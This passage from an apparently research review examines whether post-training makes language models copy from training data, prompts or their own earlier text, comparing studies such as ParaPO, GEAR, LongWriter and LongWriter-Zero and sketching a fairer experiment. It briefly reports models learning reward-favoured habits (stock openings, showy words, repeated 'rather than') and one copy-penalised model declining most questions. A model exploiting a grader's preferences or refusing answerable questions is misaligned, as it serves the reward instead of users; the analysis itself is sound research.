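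The choice of models may matter more. Tülu 3 is a newer recipe than those behind the post-trained versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA 2, and different recipes need not affect copying in the same way. But OLMo appears in both of the studies that Padmakumar and colleagues tried to reconcile, though the 30.1% drop is an average over three pairs of models and need not hold for OLMo alone.

Differences in match length explain little of the conflict between the other two studies. Lu and colleagues added up scores for runs of 5 to 12 words, and Chen and colleagues averaged them for runs of 5 to 11. On that average, the stories' score rose 29%, from 0.378 for the base model to 0.488 after the full recipe. That increase is nearly as large as the 30.1% drop for novels.

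Whether overlap rises or falls after post-training can depend on the length of the runs counted. In the speeches, the overlap in runs of 11 fell from 22.3% to 16.8% after the full recipe, while the overlap in runs of five rose slightly, from 97.9% to 98.4%. A post-trained model can therefore use more stock phrases and still copy fewer long passages. Padmakumar and colleagues counted only runs of four to six, so their results are weak evidence about copied paragraphs.

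Prompting is harder to rule out as an explanation. Padmakumar and colleagues gave base models five worked examples from the same dataset as the test. The example lines of poetry came from websites and forums, and only 35.8% of the 5-grams in lines from that dataset were new. The base model's 41.3% is close to this, as expected if it was imitating the examples. When the researchers chose unusually original examples of good quality, the share of new 6-grams in the base model's poetry rose from 56.9% to 61.4%. The choice of examples therefore had an effect, but too small to account for the post-trained model's 86.6%.

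Lu and colleagues list one instruction for novel writing, beginning "Please write a few paragraphs for a novel", and don't mention giving the base models worked examples. A base model may respond to such an instruction with something other than a novel. Its score could rise if it produces rambling text, or fall if it produces the standard wording of a web page.

A low temperature could also make base models look less original. It reduced originality in the base model that Merrill and colleagues tested but hardly affected the post-trained models that Aerni and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which may have widened the gap they found, but Padmakumar and colleagues used 1.0 and still found the post-trained model more original.

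Differences in output length are another source of uncertainty. Lu and colleagues capped the length, but a base model may write until it reaches the cap while the post-trained model stops after two paragraphs.

These studies changed too many things at once to show why they disagree. Prompting and temperature seem most likely to have distorted the results, because both can affect a base model much more than a post-trained one. The results don't show that post-training generally makes models copy more from their training data. Only one of the three comparisons tested the training stages separately, and it found the largest drop in creative writing after SFT, when the model began learning from rewards and preferences.

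That is evidence against a general incentive to recite training data, but it doesn't explain the copying in the flood report. The copied sections there came from the user's notes and the report's own earlier pages, and none of the three studies measured copying from those sources separately. The reward in the 2019 experiment increased copying from the prompt, so the effect of post-training may well depend on where the text is copied from.

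### Sameness is a different problem

Studies of variety can't replace studies of copying, although both often describe their subject as a loss of originality. A model could write one entirely new story and then produce it again for every user. A search of the training data would find no match, but the model would have very little variety. Another model could seem varied by reciting a different web page each time, while writing nothing original.

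Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through its training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 tasks, and measured how much they differed in meaning. They compared three ways of training the same base model. The "Think" models learned to reason in text before answering, the "Instruct" models learned to answer directly, and the "RL-Zero" models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of answers, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

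| Training route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from SFT, so the example answers probably mattered more than the rewards. The Think examples came from only two other models, while the Instruct examples had a wider range of sources. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and recovered some of the lost variety. Reinforcement learning by itself left variety nearly intact, but the rewards in those runs had little to do with good prose. On creative writing, the RL-Zero models beat the base model only about half the time.

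Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which aren't worth keeping, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers. About 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

After post-training, the answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. For stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A search for shared phrases would miss this similarity. Another language model preferred the post-trained stories more than 97% of the time. The comparison was between separate answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't show whether a single long report repeats itself.

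In fiction, post-training also reduces how much the model's style varies from story to story. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human-written stories at four points and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them. For stories from *The New Yorker*, variation in style between the base model's continuations was about six times the human level. It fell to 0.84 times the human level after SFT and to about half the human level after DPO. Reinforcement learning changed it little further.

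The human stories came from three sources. Two had similar styles, while the third, *The New Yorker*, was clearly different. After post-training, the model continued stories from all three in nearly the same voice. Its continuations kept less of the style they were given, which is almost the opposite of copying from the prompt. The researchers measured style, emotion and changes of topic, so their results don't show whether the model reused fewer of the stories' words.

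DPO had a large effect on style here, which suggests that preferences can make a model's writing more uniform. Li and colleagues also cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. A model can therefore learn from graders' preferences to repeat itself across stories, but whether it also learns to reuse other people's sentences is a separate question.

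Human readers notice the loss of variety, at least in poetry. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared four-line poems by Llama 3.1 70B and two post-trained versions of it, one trained with the Tülu 3 recipe. Each model wrote five poems on each of four topics, and people compared the poems in pairs. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, while the post-trained models wrote the poems judged most pleasant.

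Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for the same recipe on a smaller model, since the overlap of its poems with the Pile fell from 12.4% to 1.8%. Both results can be true because readers can find a poem predictable even if it copies nothing, such as a post-trained poem about coffee that mentions its rich aroma and the morning light. They can also be surprised by a base model's poem that contains a line from a website they have never seen.

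The contests also help explain how preference training could favour predictable writing. People's preferences barely correlated with a poem's originality (−0.08) and correlated modestly with its pleasantness (0.34). The contests were small, though, and were meant to find each model's best poem. On average, people ranked the base model's poems below the other two models', so its winning poems were not typical.

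### Whole papers from a title and an abstract

Most of these texts are far shorter than a forty-page report. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues generated much longer ones for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (October 2026). They gave models the titles and abstracts of real papers about language technology and asked for complete papers of about 6,400 words. For papers from 2019, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol wrote 5,861 words on average, GPT-5.6-sol wrote 8,453, and the older GPT-4o wrote only 1,473.

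The researchers checked whether the models were reciting the real papers by looking for runs of 13 words that appeared in both the model's paper and the body of the original. They left out runs that also appeared in the abstract, which the models had been given. For GPT-6-sol, 0.03% of runs matched when the original dated from 2019, or about two runs per paper. The longest matches were mostly reference-list entries and the titles of the original papers.

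The models had probably seen many of the original papers from 2019 in training but few or none from 2026, so recitation should produce more overlap with the 2019 papers. GPT-6-sol's overlap was 0.03% for the 2019 papers and 0.02% for the 2026 papers, so at most a little of its text was recited. Three recent Claude models had similarly low rates, from 0.04% to 0.06% for the 2019 papers and 0.02% to 0.03% for the 2026 papers.

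Zamaraeva and colleagues also tested the three stages of Tülu 3 8B. With originals from 2019, the share of matching runs was 0.52% after SFT, 0.13% after DPO and 0.10% after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found a change in the same direction in short creative writing. But the SFT model's papers were very short, so a few matches made up a larger share of the text. The researchers suspect that many of the matches were near-copies of the abstract that the search had failed to exclude.

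These results show that current models can write thousands of words without reciting one particular source, but the papers may not have been original. The check would have missed sentences taken from other papers, or an introduction repeated in the conclusion. The models were also given no notes to copy beyond an abstract. The study included no base model, so the effect of post-training as a whole remains unknown.

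The study mainly examined a smaller kind of repetition, the phrase "rather than". GPT-6-sol used it about 12 times in each paper based on a 2019 original, whereas the human authors used it about once in every two papers. Open reward models scored a sentence higher with such a phrase than with another of the same length. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that graders who compare single answers reward the phrase each time because they never see how tiresome it becomes over a whole paper.

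Repeated points could survive training in the same way, because a grader who reads short answers can't mark down a fifth section for repeating the second. But the evidence for this explanation is indirect, and results from the Tülu 3 models don't support it. Those models used the phrase no more often after DPO and reinforcement learning than after SFT.

### What a fair comparison would look like

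A fair test would compare every training stage of one open model, so that differences in size, architecture and pretraining can't affect the result. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its developers have released the training data and checkpoints. Barmina and colleagues have searched the training corpus of its 32-billion-parameter base model for copied text, so the search is feasible. Including an RL-Zero model would help show how reward affects copying without training on example answers, although its rewards would differ from those used to train a typical writing assistant.

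Each model would write a 6,000-word report from forty pages of notes. At 400 words a page, the notes and the report come to about 22,000 words, or roughly 30,000 tokens, which is within the 65,000 that the base version of Olmo 3 7B can handle. Half of the notes should concern events after the model's training ended, because a sentence in the report that matches those notes is unlikely to have come from the training data.

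The researchers would then measure three kinds of copying separately:

- from the training data, with one index for pretraining text and another for the example answers and preference data added later
- from the notes, not counting quotations and names that the report needs
- from earlier sections of the same report, using both shared wording and a reader's comparison of the points made

Searching both indexes for every model keeps the comparison fair. If the researchers searched the post-training data only for the later models, those models would have more text to match and would look less original. Counting the matches in each index separately would also show whether SFT had replaced one source of borrowed phrases with another.

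The prompt is the hardest thing to match. Li and colleagues gave their base model the beginning of a story and gave the post-trained models the same text with an instruction in a chat format, so any difference between the base model and the SFT model could come from the format as well as the training. A better design would give every model the notes, a title and an opening paragraph, and let it continue the document. The post-trained models would also write a second set of reports from an ordinary request, and comparing their two sets would show how much the format matters. Worked examples would create more problems than they solve, because each one would give the model another 6,000 words to copy.

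A fair comparison requires the same temperature for every model, but that alone is not enough. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 throughout, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. A researcher who tested only 0.6 might mistake the effect of a low temperature for an effect of pretraining. Running all the models at both settings would show whether their ranking changes.

The comparison should also account for length, because some models will stop early and others will reach 6,000 words by repeating themselves. The researchers could compare the first 2,000 words of each report, then the next 2,000 and the last 2,000, and say how many reports reached each point. Looking only at finished reports would hide the failures of models that often stop early.

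Readers who don't know which model wrote a report should judge its quality. Padmakumar and colleagues combined originality and quality into one number, the harmonic mean, so that original nonsense scores low. But a text that scores 0.9 for originality and 0.3 for quality gets 0.45, the same as a text that scores 0.45 on both. The two scores should stay separate when the question is whether models can write text that is both original and good. Researchers should report copying for all the reports and for only those that readers found acceptable. People should also write some reports from the same notes, to show how much reuse the task itself requires.

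If 20% of the base model's reports contain a copied section and the true rate after post-training is 30%, the test would need about 290 reports from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A study with 30 reports from each would probably miss it.

The base model may produce so few acceptable reports that its copying rate means little. In that case, it is more useful to compare the model after SFT with the same model after preference training. Both can follow the same request in the same format, and the incentive account's clearest prediction is about how copying changes between those two stages.

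## What happens when the prompt, the training data or the reward is changed

Comparing a model's training stages can show when copying rose or fell, but each stage changes many things at once. Experiments that change only the prompt, the training data or the reward come closer to isolating a cause.

### Asking for originality

Lu and colleagues had ChatGPT write passages for novels using several versions of the prompt, including some with instructions to be "bold and creative" or to come up with original twists. Its Creativity Index barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The researchers also varied top-p, a sampling setting that keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Raising top-p lets in less likely tokens, but it increased the index only marginally.

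The prompts quoted here ask for creativity and don't mention copying. A model could respond with a more unusual plot told in the same familiar phrases, and a measure of verbatim overlap would not detect the change.

Chen and colleagues used a more direct instruction, a system prompt (text that applies to the whole conversation) telling Tülu 3 8B not to reproduce its pretraining data. In stories, poems and speeches, the model's overlap with the Pile in 11-word runs fell only from 8.7% to 8.4%. When users asked for a well-known poem or the opening of a book, the share of answers close to the original fell much more, from 28.0% to 17.3%.

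The model could therefore follow the instruction when asked for existing text. In free writing, it may not have recognised that a phrase came from its training data, or its habit of using such phrases may have been too strong. The prompt's failure alone does not favour either explanation, but further training of the same model, described below, makes simple inability unlikely.

### Outlines and staged writing

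*LongWriter* split up writing tasks with a program called AgentWrite. The program first has the model plan a main point and a length of 200 to 1,000 words for each paragraph. It then prompts the model for one paragraph at a time. Each prompt includes the plan, everything written so far and an instruction not to repeat the earlier text.

With AgentWrite, GPT-4o's length score on requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words rose from 5.6 to 86.8 out of 100. Its quality score rose from 85.3 to 87.5, although GPT-4o was judging its own writing. Across all the requests, its ratings for breadth and depth rose by 5%, and its ratings for coherence and clarity fell by 2%.

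The researchers noticed that the staged texts sometimes restated earlier paragraphs and often stopped to summarise. They didn't count these repeats, so the experiment can't show whether an outline reduces copying. Some repetition remained even though the model had a plan, its own earlier text and an instruction not to repeat it. This is weak evidence against the idea that models repeat themselves only because they lack a plan.

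In another version, the model wrote each paragraph from the plan without seeing the others. Its quality score on the longest requests fell from 87.5 to 80.9, with the largest drop in coherence. A model that can't see the earlier paragraphs can't copy them, but it can't build on them either, and two paragraphs can still make the same point by accident. The researchers didn't compare repetition in the two versions, so we don't know how much of it depends on the model seeing its earlier text.

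These results favour inability as the explanation for limits on length, since GPT-4o wrote far more when it had help with planning. They don't settle whether copying comes from inability or learned incentive.

### Guiding the choice of tokens

A program can also intervene while a model is writing, by changing the probabilities of the next token. GLoBo, a method by He and colleagues, does this. They tested it on VOLTBench, their benchmark for how much the length of a model's output varies between runs. Once a section reaches its target length, GLoBo waits for a sentence or line to end, then makes the next section's title much more probable. If neither comes within about 100 tokens, it forces the title in anyway. It also stops the model from ending the text before the last section and from using closing phrases such as "I hope these".

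When asked for a 100-section story of about 20,000 words, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 445 words and 10 sections on its own. With GLoBo, it averaged 15,651 words and 88 sections. A language model scored the quality of the stories at 86.7% in both conditions.

GLoBo also reduced repetition. In a separate analysis, repeated three-word runs made up 69.3% of the ordinary model's text and 3.9% with GLoBo. The ordinary model's figure had a standard deviation of 36 points across outputs, so some outputs were probably long loops. GLoBo may have lowered the average mainly by cutting these loops short when it moved the model on to the next section. This measure also misses scenes retold in new words.

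GLoBo doesn't change the model's parameters, so Qwen2.5-7B must already have been able to keep producing passable text far beyond the point where it usually stops. This is evidence against the simplest version of the inability explanation. But GLoBo kept track of the sections for the model, and sections of about 180 words need little planning.

Another of the paper's results fits the capability account better. He and colleagues tracked models' attention to their instructions as they wrote a 40-part diary. In the small model Qwen2.5-3B, this attention rose at the start of each entry, then fell to almost nothing after about 1,500 tokens. From then on, the model repeated itself. The researchers call this a correlation, but it is what one would expect if a model repeats itself after losing track of its task.

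A repetition penalty is a blunter method that makes every token that has already appeared less probable. With the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 2,967 words, but its quality score fell from 86.7% to 76.7%. This drop fits the capability account, which predicts that quality falls when a model is kept from repeating itself. However, the penalised scores varied widely, and the penalty could hurt even a capable writer because a story needs to repeat its characters' names.

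### Longer training examples

*LongWriter* also tested whether models write short answers because they trained on short examples. The researchers made three training sets from 180,000 chatbot answers by removing every answer longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. They fine-tuned the base model GLM-4-9B on each set. The longest outputs from the three resulting models were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words.

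The last two training sets contained 98% and 99.9% of the original examples. Adding roughly 3,400 answers of 1,000 to 2,000 words therefore doubled the maximum length. Such a small change seems more likely to have taught the model when to stop than how to write.

The researchers then added 6,000 much longer texts, which GPT-4o had written using AgentWrite. The table compares this with two other additions to the same general examples. In one, each long text began with its plan. In the other, the long texts came from pretraining data, and a language model invented a request for each one. Scores are out of 100.

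| Added to the general examples | Length score, all requests | Length score, 4,000–20,000 words | Quality score, 4,000–20,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.1 | 0 | 71.9 |
| 6,000 staged texts | 78.6 | 80.3 | 77.3 |
| The same texts with their plans | 80.9 | 81.4 | 75.0 |
| 6,000 long texts from pretraining data | 44.8 | 0 | 69.9 |

The staged texts extended the model's output to between 10,000 and 20,000 words. The long texts from pretraining data didn't help, so length alone doesn't make an example useful. The researchers attribute the failure to messy web text and invented requests that didn't resemble real ones.

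None of these scores measures copying. To check that the long outputs were coherent, the researchers tested how well two other models could predict them. The models predicted the text better towards the end, and the researchers took this as a sign that later passages depended on earlier ones. But a report full of copied sections could also do well on this test, because repeated text is easy to predict.

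He and colleagues later tested LongWriter-8B, a version built on Llama 3.1 8B. In one set of story tests, it kept up with targets of up to 100,000 tokens and 500 chapters, further than any other model did. Yet in their main comparison, the 100-section story, it averaged only 6,320 words and 45 sections. These results are hard to reconcile, though its length varied greatly from run to run.

In the main comparison, LongWriter-8B's stories scored 66.7% for quality, the lowest of nine models. The ordinary post-trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.0%, but its stories averaged only 350 words. According to He and colleagues, LongWriter-8B often reached its length through meaningless repetition.

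The long examples may have stopped the model from ending early and so exposed its inability to continue well, which would fit the capability account. But the model may also have learned to repeat itself from these examples, because GPT-4o wrote them through AgentWrite, whose texts sometimes restated earlier paragraphs. Training on the same texts with the restatements removed would help separate these explanations.

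### Preferring a paraphrase to the original

With ParaPO, Chen and colleagues changed which text training favours. The method has three steps:

1. Find text that the model has memorised. The researchers ran the continuation test described earlier on a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that the model reproduced most closely.
2. Have a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, rewrite each 96-token passage in different words.
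3. Train the model with DPO, marking the paraphrase as better and the memorised passage as worse.

If $x$ is the memorised passage and $y$ its paraphrase, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve used earlier. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the paraphrase ten times as probable and the original a tenth as probable, the loss falls to about 0.49.

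The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B. "Web continuation" is the share of web passages for which the model's continuation contained more than half of the real next 32 tokens, in the same order but not necessarily together. "Quotation recall" applies the same test to the first 50 words of the model's answers to requests for famous texts. AlpacaEval 2 is a general test of following instructions, and higher scores are better.

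| Model | Overlap in creative writing | Web continuation | Quotation recall | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 28.0% | 32.8 |
| ParaPO on random passages | 7.1% | 18.3% | 24.5% | 33.9 |
| ParaPO | 5.5% | 15.7% | 5.5% | 32.6 |
| ParaPO with a copying switch, set to "No" | 3.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 5.2 |
| Switch and general preference data, set to "No" | 6.3% | 7.6% | 10.5% | 23.9 |
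| Switch and general preference data, set to "Yes" | 8.6% | 16.1% | 27.5% | 34.8 |

ParaPO cut overlap in creative writing by more than a third, although the training pairs were web passages rather than stories or poems. But the model also lost most of its ability to quote. This is a serious side effect, because a report on flood defences, for example, sometimes needs the exact words of a law or a witness.

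To restore quotation, the researchers trained versions with a system prompt that read either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No", and marked the memorised passage as better in pairs with "Yes". Together with some general preference data, this produced a model that could still quote when set to "Yes" and copied less when set to "No". The setting changed overlap in creative writing by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points when the untreated model was given the instruction.

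However, setting the switch to "No" lowered the AlpacaEval score, severely in the version trained without general preference data. Plain ParaPO avoided this loss, so copying less doesn't have to make answers worse. Chen and colleagues didn't rate the quality of the stories, poems and speeches, so the new wording could have been original or merely odd.

The reduction was mostly in long copied runs. In stories, overlap in 11-word runs fell from 7.5% to 3.8%, while overlap in five-word runs fell only from 97.4% to 97.0%. The researchers suspect that the model begins to recite as before, then departs from the memorised text once the run gets long.

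ParaPO shows that changing what training favours changes how much a model copies, as both the incentive account and the pretraining-habit explanation predict. The pretraining habit is the better explanation here, because the untreated base model copied more than Tülu 3 did, and ParaPO also reduced the base model's overlap, from 17.3% to 12.9%.

### Rewarding overlap with the right text

Fang and colleagues changed the reward for models that copy from their prompts. Their method, GEAR, works on questions whose answers depend on a few passages in a long document. It treats these passages as key evidence and everything else as distractors. The reward is

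$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+\alpha\,O_{\text{key}}-\beta\,O_{\text{dist}}.$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $O_{\text{key}}$ is the share of three-token runs in the model's working that also occur in the key evidence. $O_{\text{dist}}$ is the share that occur in the distractors but not in the key evidence. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.1 and $\beta$ was 0.3.

Suppose two models answer correctly, and 30% of the runs in each model's working match the key evidence. If another 10% of the first model's runs match distractors, its reward is 1 + 0.03 − 0.03 = 1.00. If another 50% of the second model's runs do, its reward is 1 + 0.03 − 0.15 = 0.88. Accuracy still affects the reward most, because a wrong answer loses a full point.

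The training set had 3,200 problems. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of three models tested, on contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. Ruler and LongBench-v2 are tests of finding and using information in long documents, and the accuracy column averages four such tests.

| Training | Overlap with prompt, Ruler | Overlap with prompt, LongBench-v2 | Length of working, LongBench-v2 (tokens) | Average accuracy |
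|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 24.9% | 5,657 | 73.7 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 35.7% | 27.2% | 4,677 | 80.2 |
| Accuracy and key evidence | 36.6% | 28.5% | 6,833 | 78.5 |
| Full GEAR reward | 27.0% | 22.6% | 3,989 | 82.3 |

Rewarding accuracy alone made copying slightly more common on one test and slightly less common on the other, so it created no consistent incentive to copy. Adding a reward for overlap with key evidence led to more copying and lower accuracy than rewarding accuracy alone. Only the full reward reduced copying on both tests, and it gave the best accuracy. The accuracy gains were larger with documents of 128,000 tokens, four times the length of the longest prompts used in training.

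For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, the distractor penalty lowered accuracy when used without the reward for key evidence. Average accuracy was 72.0 when training rewarded accuracy and penalized distractors, 78.5 when it rewarded accuracy alone, and 81.3 with full GEAR. Fang and colleagues think the penalty by itself also discouraged useful copying. Pham and colleagues' copy penalty had a similar side effect, leading one of their models to decline most questions.

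GEAR's results fit the incentive account, under which penalising copying in the reward should reduce it without lowering quality. A pretraining habit explains the results at least as well, because the models already copied before GEAR training and rewarding accuracy alone had little effect on how much they copied.

GEAR concerns the reasoning a model writes before its answer, where nobody asks for original wording. It would also be the wrong reward for the flood report, because the notes on the old wall are relevant evidence and the model would earn points for transcribing them.

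### Rewarding long writing

LongWriter-Zero is the most extensive intervention in this group and the only one that used reinforcement learning on prose thousands of words long. Wu and colleagues first trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on another 30 billion tokens of books, reports and other long texts. They then applied 150 steps of reinforcement learning, with outputs of up to 14,000 tokens and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

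The reward had three equally weighted parts:

- Length: the full reward went to texts within a target range. A request for 3,000 words had a range of 2,700 to 3,300, so a text of 1,350 words earned half the reward.
- Writing quality: a reward model trained on human preferences scored fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
- Format: the output had to contain one block of planning followed by one answer, with a penalty for repeated content.

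For each request, the model wrote several texts, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Besides the slightly altered repeats mentioned earlier, the model used stock openings such as "Early morning..." and unnecessary sophisticated-sounding words, because the writing reward tended to be higher for both.

This is direct evidence that a reward can teach a model to write low-effort, formulaic text, as the incentive account holds. But the researchers don't report how often these faults occurred, or how often the base model repeated itself before training.

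The paper's other experiments support the capability account. Planning raised the model's rating on the paper's own benchmark, Arena-Write, from 668 to 1,221, as described earlier, and the extra 30 billion tokens of training raised it further to 1,447. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on *LongWriter*'s examples and other writing data gave a rating of 964, so reinforcement learning did better than imitation only when the model planned first.

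*LongWriter* had found almost no benefit from putting plans in its training examples. One possible reason is that imitation taught its model to produce a plan whether or not it helped, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded plans that led to better texts. The two projects also used different models and benchmarks, so their results aren't directly comparable.

The Arena-Write ratings warrant some caution because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was also the starting point for the reward model that scored writing quality, so both may miss the same faults. In a separate test, human annotators also preferred LongWriter-Zero's texts to those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, so the improvement isn't just a bias shared by the two models. But these comparisons measured which text was better, not how much of it was new.

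Wu and colleagues also did not report a version trained without the repetition penalty. Their experiments separate the effects of planning and extra pretraining, but do not separate the effects of the three rewards from one another.

### Latent ability or new ability

If an intervention doesn't change a model's parameters, any improvement must come from abilities the model already had or from the help it received. The more training an intervention involves, and the more closely that training resembles the final task, the more likely the model is to have learned something new.

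ParaPO provides the clearest case of a latent ability. Training on only 16,000 short pairs, none of them a creative writing task, changed the wording of stories and speeches. The paraphrases came from a larger model, so they could have taught the smaller one new ways to phrase things. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained the base model only to imitate the paraphrases, and its overlap in creative writing barely changed, from 17.3% to 17.8%. The effect of ParaPO therefore depended on learning to reject the memorised version, which suggests that the model could already produce other wording.

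That ability is limited to choosing different words within a passage. A model that can rephrase 96 tokens may still be unable to write a fifth section that adds something to the second.

GEAR also seems to have changed the model's habits more than it added a new skill. Training took about 100 steps. The comparison model was trained the same way but rewarded only for accuracy, without the two overlap terms, so the difference in copying must come mainly from the reward. The accuracy gains on much longer documents are harder to classify, because selecting relevant evidence may itself be a skill the model learned from the reward.

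*LongWriter* concludes that models already had the potential to write at length and only needed suitable examples. The experiment with the three length limits supports this for length, since a few thousand slightly longer answers made such a difference. But the 6,000 long texts from pretraining data failed, and they might have been enough if the model had only needed to learn that long answers were wanted. GPT-4o's staged texts may therefore also have taught it how to organise a long answer, though LongWriter-8B's poor results in VOLTBench suggest that any such learning was limited.

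LongWriter-Zero's training probably both drew out existing ability and added new ability. Before the extra pretraining, the model learned to plan usefully from rewards alone, without example plans. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model at least occasionally produces, so the model must already have had some ability to plan. Training could still have combined weak skills into a much more reliable one, as Wang and colleagues found with chains of operations. The extra pretraining used 30 billion tokens of long texts. That is a large amount of training on the kind of writing in question, so the later gain of 226 rating points could well reflect new ability.

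Sampling the starting models many times would make these judgements more certain. If Qwen2.5-32B, when told to plan, occasionally wrote a coherent, original text of several thousand words before reinforcement learning, then the training mainly made such texts more frequent. Wu and colleagues report ratings during training, but not how often the base model produces such a text.

### Missing cells in the crossed experiment

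The crossed experiment described earlier would vary the penalty for reuse and how much planning a report requires. None of the published interventions described here tests any of the four resulting combinations on actual reports.

The two cells with low planning demand at least have substitutes. ParaPO compares a model's short creative writing before and after training that disfavours memorised text. Pham and colleagues compare answers of a paragraph or less from models trained with and without a copy penalty. GEAR makes the same comparison for a penalty on overlap with distractors, but in reasoning.

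There is less evidence for the two cells with high planning demand. LongWriter-Zero had a penalty for repetition and wrote long texts, but Wu and colleagues give no rate of copying and no matching model without the penalty. *LongWriter*'s models had no such penalty, but they can't serve as the comparison because they began from different base models and were trained differently. AgentWrite and GLoBo change how much planning the model has to do for itself, but leave the reward unchanged. So no one has yet measured whether a penalty for reuse works as well on a report that needs planning as on one that doesn't.
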